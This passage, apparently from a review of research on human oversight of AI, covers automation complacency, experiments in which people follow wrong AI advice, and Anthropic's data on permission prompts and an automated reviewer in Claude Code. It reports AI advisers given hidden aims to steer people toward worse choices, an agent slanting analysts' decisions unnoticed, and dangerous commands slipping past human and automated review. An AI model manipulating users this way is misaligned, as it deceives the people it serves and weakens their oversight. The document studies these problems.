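If a manager's sensitivity is 2, *h* is 60 minutes, *L* is 600 and one draft in ten is wrong, the best criterion is 1, which catches 84% of mistakes and rejects 16% of sound drafts. If the AI improves until one draft in fifty is wrong, the best criterion rises to about 1.85, and the manager catches 56% of mistakes and rejects 3% of sound drafts. Detection drops by a third, although the manager reads just as attentively and still uses the best criterion. If the error rate had instead stayed at 10% and fatigue had lowered the manager's sensitivity to 1, the best criterion would catch 69% of mistakes and reject 31% of sound drafts. The share of mistakes caught falls in both cases, but false alarms fall in the first and rise in the second, so a firm has to record both measures to distinguish a sensible adjustment from fatigue.

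Early research attributed the low-prevalence effect mainly to a shift in the criterion, and the results of attempts to reduce the effect fit that explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven changes that Wolfe and other researchers tried helped people find more rare targets, and that it also produced more false alarms. Habit contributes to the effect too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get so used to pressing the "absent" button that they press it before they finish looking.

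Eye-tracking studies complicate this account. As Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, people often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would a common one. Dewis and colleagues suspected that people's minds were wandering. They had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

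People who searched for rare targets missed more of them but raised fewer false alarms, the pattern that a higher criterion produces. When people's minds wandered, they made more errors of both kinds, which suggests lower sensitivity. Dewis and colleagues attribute most of the low-prevalence effect to mind wandering, though they think rarity also has a direct effect. The evidence is not yet conclusive, because they could not assign people to daydream, and something else, such as fatigue, may have caused both the wandering and the misses. The statistical model that best fitted the misses also had no link between rarity and mind wandering, and without that link mind wandering cannot explain why people miss rare targets more often.

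### Whether looking less is a mistake

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. A person with several tasks has to divide attention among them, and it is sensible to look less often at a system that seldom fails. Someone who does this perfectly will still miss some failures. Suppose a gauge stays red for ten seconds at a time and the best plan, given everything else on the screen, is to glance at it every twenty seconds. A person following that plan will catch half of the red signals. An observer who saw only the 50% detection rate might call the person complacent, even though they followed the best plan.

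To show that people look less often than the best strategy requires, an experimenter has to record where they look, for example by tracking their eyes or making them click to uncover each display. Participants also need to know how much a missed failure counts compared with a lapse in steering, because otherwise no strategy is best. The experimenter should calculate the best strategy using only what participants could have learned about the automation so far, since they can't plan around a failure rate they have had no chance to observe. Skitka's students were not told how much either kind of mistake counted, so nobody can work out how often they should have checked the gauges.

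People can also look straight at something without noticing it. Shin cites an experiment in which radiologists searched a chest scan for nodules, and 83% failed to report a picture of a gorilla that experimenters had added, though many of them had looked straight at it. From gaze measurements alone, they would have seemed to monitor the scan well.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compared data from an earlier flight simulation with a calculated optimum for dividing attention. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the others, which suggests that they did make mistakes. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as the automation's good record lengthens. Poor monitoring may therefore reflect people still learning how to divide their attention.

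That conclusion depends on how the model values attention. The model's best strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was, whereas in Lijo's model of checking time, a reviewer should check less as the error rate falls. Researchers using the two models could therefore disagree about whether the same person was looking too little.

Commission errors are harder to justify as efficient. A student who ignores a gauge that isn't drawing attention saves the effort of looking at it. But a student who receives an instruction is already dealing with the event, and the gauge that contradicts the instruction is on the same screen. The students knew that the gauge was always right and believed that nearly one in five instructions was wrong. Following most of the wrong instructions makes sense only if glancing at the gauge would have taken a great deal of time or effort.

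### An attentional explanation, and whether experts are immune

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed two decades of such experiments and explained complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct attention. Complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one and attention drifts to the work that visibly needs doing. Automation bias also depends partly on attention, since a person may skip the gauges after an automated instruction, or look at them without taking in what they show. This explanation fits the finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that people monitored well when they had no other task. It does not resolve Moray and Inagaki's objection, because the shift of attention could be either a sensible choice or a mistake.

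Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. They write that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that some training helps a little. Telling students that they must verify each of the machine's instructions, displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, and adding a second crew member all made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, cut the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. Automation bias also persisted in a parallel study of two-person pilot crews.

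### How much of the task the machine takes over

Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The *degree* of automation is higher when it covers the later of these stages or leaves the person less to do within a stage. A model that summarises bids has a low degree of automation, one that recommends a supplier has a higher degree, and an agent that places the order has the highest of the three.

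*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see how the degree of automation affects the people using it. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they coped worse when it failed and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. If this holds for AI models, a firm that wants a manager to stay alert when choosing between bids might ask the model for a table of their terms without a recommendation, and accept that the manager will take longer to decide.

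Eighteen experiments are limited evidence for such advice. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether existing data on human performance can guide the design of complex workplaces, and whether the framework predicts much in them. Control-room staff have years of training, colleagues to consult and procedures to follow, which few simulations reproduce.

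### How far the findings apply to AI-written text and code

The conditions that impaired monitoring in these experiments are common in offices. Reviewers have other work, the model's performance is fairly steady, and most drafts contain no errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) applies the research to clinicians who review AI-written notes and messages, and warns that they may become less vigilant if the models rarely err. It adds that people remember what they write better than what they read, so clinicians may recall less about a patient when a digital scribe drafts their notes. That could make a missing symptom harder to notice, because the clinician's memory may be the only other record of it.

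The failures in these experiments were obvious to anyone who looked, because the gauges were always accurate and clearly showed whether a reading was in the red zone. By contrast, a wrong notice period in a contract summary looks just like a correct one, and nothing in the summary shows that a clause was omitted, so a reviewer has to read and interpret the contract to find either error. Reviewers of text may therefore miss errors even when fully attentive, and their low detection rates are weaker evidence of inattention than low rates in these experiments.

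Checking a bid comparison also takes much longer than glancing at a gauge (20 minutes versus about a second), so leaving a draft unread is more often the right decision. But a draft can still be checked later, whereas a student who looked away for ten seconds could lose the chance to catch a failure.

Attention may also fade less when the work requires thought. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* studied monitoring that relied more on judgement than on eyesight. Over time, people had more lapses and became less inclined to report a signal when they guessed, but their judgements also became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out, and performance changed only modestly. If reading contracts works the same way, detection may decline less over an afternoon of it than over an afternoon of watching gauges.

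Errors were also far more frequent in Skitka's simulation than in much AI output. Her students handled an event about every 40 seconds, and the aid was wrong on 12 of the 100 events. A manager who reviews five drafts a day from a model that errs on one in a hundred would receive about one wrong draft a month. An hour-long session cannot reproduce such long gaps between errors, so the simulations may understate how far attention falls over months of mostly correct drafts. Randomised experiments with present-day AI advice directly test how people respond to wrong text, though most of them are short too.

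## Randomised experiments on people using AI advice

In recent experiments, researchers gave physicians, teachers, data analysts and members of the public wrong or slanted AI advice and recorded what they did with it. Most of these experiments assigned people to conditions at random, so any differences between the groups before they received the advice were due to chance.

### Physicians and a failing AI

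In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They describe the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians. Everyone read that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

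Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half first recorded their own answer and could change it after seeing the recommendation. This procedure, a form of cognitive forcing, had reduced over-reliance in some earlier experiments.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Their initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but they lost accuracy when they switched to the AI's answer. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block, so each switch replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

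Few people noticed the decline. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned it without prompting, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked whether anything about the system had changed. On five-point scales, trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03, and people's confidence in their own answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04. Confidence fell sooner than trust, even though people's unaided accuracy had not fallen. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

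The first drop in reliability was also hard to spot. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time unaided and makes mistakes independently of the AI. The physician and the AI would disagree on 2.6 recordings in ten when the AI is 90% accurate, and on 4.4 when it is 60% accurate. A physician who knows that heart sounds are difficult could easily attribute the roughly two extra disagreements to their own mistakes. That would be harder in the last block, where they would disagree with the AI on eight in ten.

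All participants saw the four blocks in the same order, so the effects of practice or tiredness could be mixed with those of the AI's decline. The mismatched traces appeared only in the last block, where the AI was always wrong, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Physicians in a clinic would also be able to see the patient and consult other test results, but they would have less time and more distractions.

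### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and they do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the physicians fell short of the AI's 90%. In the later blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than unaided people.

Either standard can be too easy to meet. Anyone who gets a single answer right beats an AI that is always wrong, so passing the first standard in the last block means little. A person can meet the second standard by copying every answer from an excellent AI. A hospital that wants oversight to add something should require the person and the AI together to do at least as well as the better of the two alone.

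In their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and compared people working with AI against the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to help where people alone had outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI had outperformed them. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but if the pattern still holds, human reviewers should now lower accuracy on more tasks because models have improved.

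### Answering when "I don't know" would be better

People can decline to answer a question when they doubt an AI's answer and have none of their own. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could consult an AI, and everyone could decline any question. The researchers chose questions that the AI, a small model called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

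In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. A repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers gave 44% and 3%. The next three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Where it was, a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents and "I don't know" cost nothing. The results from one of these, in which 843 people took part and those playing for money saw a reminder of the payments with every question, were typical:

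| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

*Share of all questions. The last column comes from subtracting the other two from 100%.*

With those payments, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. Over six questions, people without the AI lost about 3 cents on average, while people with it lost about 36 cents, which was most of their basic pay of 30 British pence.

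Incentives helped a little. When money was at stake, people consulted the AI for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI's presence would weaken the effect of incentives on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but there was no evidence of this in any of the three experiments. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, people declined to answer 1% of questions without money at stake and 7% with it.

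The AI also made people more confident in their wrong answers. In the one experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people without the AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, and people with it rated theirs at 76.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, the results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know this. Someone who has found AI to be right about most factual questions has good reason to expect it to be right about a film, and so to answer rather than say "I don't know". Moray and Inagaki's objection to the cockpit studies applies here too, because six questions without feedback gave people little chance to learn that the AI was unreliable.

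People with the AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some must have dropped an answer they knew, or could have worked out, in favour of the AI's. That is harder to excuse than the rest of the result. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open how willing people would be to say "I don't know" if the AI were usually right. In their own checks, several leading models answered most of these film questions correctly.

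### Experts who change a right answer

To tell whether advice changed someone's answer, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because one common DNA test requires that level. The AI was a real image-recognition system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

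The experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they used the AI. But in 38 of the 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been right without the AI switched to agree with its wrong estimate. In another 29, an expert went from wrong to right. So the AI could make estimates more accurate on average without putting more of them on the correct side of the threshold that matters for treatment.

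The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those on which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often wrong advice misled the experts. Suppose the AI put a quarter of the images on the wrong side of the cutoff, affecting 140 assessments, and the experts had been right alone in 100 of these. The 38 reversals would then be 38% of the assessments in which the AI could have misled someone. But the experts never repeated the task without the AI, and such estimates vary a good deal from one attempt to the next, so some of the 38 might have changed anyway.

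Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies using the same measure in other branches of medicine found rates of 6% to 11%. They also cite a 2017 meta-analysis that found wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

Numerical estimates also allow a finer measure than right or wrong. The *weight of advice* is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

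where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Someone who ignores it gives it 0, and someone who adopts it completely gives it 1. In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate.

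Rosbach and colleagues call this *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. However, giving the AI's estimate a weight near one half may be sensible, because averaging two independent estimates is the best policy if they are equally accurate. The mistake is to give good and bad advice the same weight. A pathologist who moves halfway towards every AI estimate will improve on average but still go wrong whenever the AI is far off.

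Half of the images came with a time limit. Under time pressure, the experts gave the AI's advice more weight. Wrong advice did not mislead them more often, but when it did, their estimates were further from the truth. Experts with more years of practice, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. Experience was not randomly assigned, so other differences between junior and senior pathologists may explain its link with reliance.

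### When several answers are defensible

Experts make many choices that, unlike judging whether a heart sound is normal, have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysts to estimate how well an advisory programme for farmers had worked. The analysts specialised in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. They spent about an hour on the task, using Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report.

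The client was a fictional farming cooperative whose board would extend the programme if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four choices that the analysts had to make before they could recommend anything:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare how farms changed over time or to compare their levels, adjusted for other differences
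- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to larger producers

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the analyst didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and concede if the data clearly favoured the other option.

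The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among the many who had already taken a side, analysts were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick points out, but an effect this large hardly depends on that.

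A fifth coin flip set whether the agent favoured extending the programme or ending it. This had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation, roughly 20 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a group of 50. But the agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier choices, because each could move the estimate by several percentage points and push it past the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

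Afterwards the analysts could mostly recall what they had chosen, and over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. In their written explanations, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. A manager reading those explanations would have struggled to tell how much the agent had contributed.

The agent also seems to have made the work faster and sounder. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a median time of 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without, and serious flaws in method or code in 6% of analyses with it and 55% without. The comparison was not randomised. According to another Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), 11 of the 61 analysts recruited had chosen to work without the agent. The percentages therefore correspond to about three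 flawed analyses out of 50 with the agent and six out of 11 without. So large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but analysts who turn down an AI tool may differ from the rest in skill, habits or how seriously they take a paid exercise.

It is hard to say whether these analysts relied on the agent too much. Over-reliance usually means accepting a wrong answer, and none of the options was wrong. The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, but this does not prove that they thought too little, since some may have weighed its argument and found it convincing. Herdagdelen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The trial also had no human adviser for comparison, and a well-informed colleague who argued one side might have swayed just as many people.

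Suppose the purchasing manager has to choose whether to compare bids by first-year price or by total cost over three years. Both are reasonable, and if the manager has no view, following the AI's suggestion does no harm. But the manager may know something the AI doesn't, such as that the firm is short of cash this year, which favours comparing first-year prices. Accepting the AI's suggestion without thinking would then waste that knowledge. So whether the manager considered the alternative is a better test of over-reliance here than whether they agreed with the AI.

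A shared slant can also make separate analyses look like independent confirmation. Two analysts who each follow the same slant 86% of the time will agree on a given choice about 76% of the time. They will agree on all four choices about 33% of the time, compared with 6% if they chose at random. IT之家 reports that the researchers worry about such false consensus among teams that use the same model, including teams that review AI for safety.

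People can also misjudge advice when one option is better than the others. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. They rated four options, one of which was best by design, before and after consulting an AI. Two of the three AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions. In those decisions, 87% and 79% of people called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A firm that asks its staff whether an AI tool is helpful would therefore learn little about whether its advice is sound.

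### Distrust and under-reliance

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people who say they distrust AI correct it more readily. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others, so the proposed mark was always three points off. The researchers randomly labelled the proposed mark as a colleague's or an AI's, and the teachers then gave their own mark.

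When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, and those who thought it came from an AI gave marks 1.6 points away. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

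Yet these teachers rated the AI below a human colleague on ability, fairness and responsibility, and on average they were somewhat unwilling to let an AI grade at all. They relied on the AI despite their low trust in it, which is consistent with Lee and See's account. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent, and that this explains most of the effect. But they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and the explanation fits poorly with the low average ratings.

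The label's effect is also small compared with the errors that teachers left uncorrected under either label. Teachers closed only about half of the three-point gap when a harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, even though they could see the right answer. Much of the apparent deference to AI may be a general reluctance to overturn a mark that someone else has already given.

Other research finds that people give advice too little weight. Rosbach and colleagues cite work showing that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate, when moving halfway would usually make them more accurate. Psychologists call people's reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, even when it is good, *algorithm aversion*.

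The heart-sound experiment also shows under-reliance, although the paper is mainly about the AI's failures. In the first block, the AI was right on nine of the ten recordings, and the physicians averaged 8.1. They must have rejected just under 10% of the AI's correct recommendations if none of them caught its one mistake, and about 21% if all of them did.

In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the physicians gave the same answer as the AI 42% of the time. If they rejected correct advice and accepted wrong advice at the same rates with an AI that really was 96% accurate, then in 100 recordings they would reject between 9 and 20 of its 96 correct recommendations and accept one or two of its four wrong ones. Most of their mistakes would come from relying on the AI too little. The rates would probably shift as people got to know the AI, and a missed heart murmur can do more harm than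 an unnecessary referral. Still, an experiment that reports only how often people follow wrong advice leaves out how often they reject correct advice, which may do more harm overall when the AI is reliable.

### Frequent errors and short sessions

Researchers plant far more errors in the AI's advice than people would meet in ordinary use. The AI was wrong about half of the heart sounds, nearly all of the film questions and all of the students' marks. Frequent errors give each participant many chances to be misled, so a study with 48 people can detect an effect. But they also make the results a poor guide to whether an AI is worth using, because hardly anyone would keep using a tool that was wrong half the time.

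Reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, as the luggage-screening studies found, so people may catch a smaller share of AI errors at work than in these experiments, where the error rate was high. But people at work also find out about some of their mistakes, which could help them catch more. A purchasing manager learns something about the AI that drafted a comparison when the chosen supplier delivers the wrong parts, whereas someone answering six film questions gets no such feedback. Real losses may sharpen attention too, as even ten cents a question did to some extent.

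Short sessions are hard to avoid. If one bid comparison in fifty is wrong, a manager would have to review about 1,000 to encounter 20 errors. At 20 minutes each, that is more than eight weeks of full-time work. Researchers could instead give 100 managers ten comparisons each, which would cover the same 20 errors in an afternoon. But about 82 of those managers would never see an error, and none would have worked with the AI long enough to get used to it being right.

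## Records and tests of approval and automated review in coding agents

Most experiments use short sessions and frequent errors. Coding agents let oversight be studied over longer periods, because developers approve or refuse the agents' actions many times a day and the software can log every decision. A researcher with over a thousand participants can also keep errors rare by showing each person only one. Most of the evidence on coding agents concerns Claude Code and comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results.

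### How a coding agent asks permission

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. The agent reads the project's files, edits some of them and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in manual mode the agent can read files in its working folders freely but has to ask before most edits, shell commands and network requests. It asks through a *permission prompt*, which shows the proposed action and lets the developer allow or refuse it.

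Developers see many prompts because one task takes many such steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a developer who approves every step can't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with a conventional prompt took a median of 16 seconds per decision. At that pace, 200 prompts would take almost an hour.

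People also run several agents at once. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, so employees could give each hour of an agent's work at most ten minutes of attention. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that these agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that the study does not discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. A waiting agent gives its supervisor a reason to approve its requests quickly, even though the wait may cost the firm little.

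Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the developer's place. Anthropic released it in March 2026 and made it the default on most plans in August.

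### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August they approved 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users were clicking reflexively. When the agent asked them to approve a plan instead of a single action, users rejected 39% of the plans.

A high approval rate does not prove inattention. If 2% of proposed actions deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, only slightly fewer than someone who approves everything without reading. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have stopped reading or newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions.

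The rejected plans show that users are willing to refuse, but not that they read plans more carefully. A plan bundles many actions, and one objection is enough to reject it. If each action had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, a plan of 16 independent actions would draw at least one 39% of the time. People also reject safe plans because they would prefer a different approach, so measuring how well they catch dangerous actions requires knowing which actions were dangerous.

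### One dangerous command among routine ones

To test whether people would approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

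Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

The drop after a long run of harmless prompts fits the research on complacency, and the rarity of the dangerous command probably lowered detection too, as it does in luggage screening. But testers approved five in six dangerous commands even early on, so boredom within the session explains only part of the result. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

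With 1,053 people, the 13.6% is precise to within about two percentage points, but it is less clear how far it applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and some may have correctly assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. If they refused 3%, as users do in ordinary work, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.8, so they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones only poorly.

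### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety software had flagged all of them. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

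Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects and real losses, but the users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have offered more chances to do serious damage. The percentages also depend on which sessions the software flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, and six in each did serious harm. If the software flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe.

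Anthropic published both comparisons to justify changing a product's default setting, and it compared the automated reviewer with a typical user, not a careful one. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he notes that the automated reviewer let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

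### How experienced users supervise agents

Users can oversee an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more of the agent's turns, the stretches from when it starts working until it stops. The share of turns interrupted rose from 5% at around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

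Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions would occur even if people were no more watchful, because a user who is asked to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, without interrupting it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither figure measures whether users would stop a harmful command in time, and a deletion may take less than a second.

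The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data covers people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention however closely the user watches.

Human involvement was lower on complex work. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, among agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The agent's questions may partly make up for the lower involvement, since each one directs the user's attention to a particular decision. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most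 complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

About 8,000 of the nearly one million actions in this sample (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If software could reliably identify these actions beforehand, a firm could require approval only for them and remove more than 99% of approval prompts.

### Checking the wrong thing

Besides answering permission prompts while an agent works, the developer has to judge whether the finished code is right. After their interviews about lapses in oversight, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it had a *silent defect*, which passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions explained that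 the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Yet they had nearly always done some checking of their own:

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
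| Looked for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not.

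Anthropic's testers probably approved dangerous commands because they barely read them, whereas most of these participants looked at the code but tested the wrong thing. A reminder to check would have helped in only six cases. In most of the others, participants needed to work out what could be wrong. Python skill helped with that. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

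Feedback seemed to help too. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check the code, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks.

A visible failure may sharpen attention only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with failed tests, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people contributed to the second figure.

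The 39% depends heavily on the defects chosen, because the rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. A third of the tasks also had a silent defect, far more than a developer would expect from a good model.

### How an automated reviewer judges an action

According to Anthropic, the March version of Claude Code's automated reviewer lets the agent read files and make edits inside the project without review. The developer can inspect and undo those edits later. For most other actions, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and it removes the rest because a web page may contain hostile instructions.

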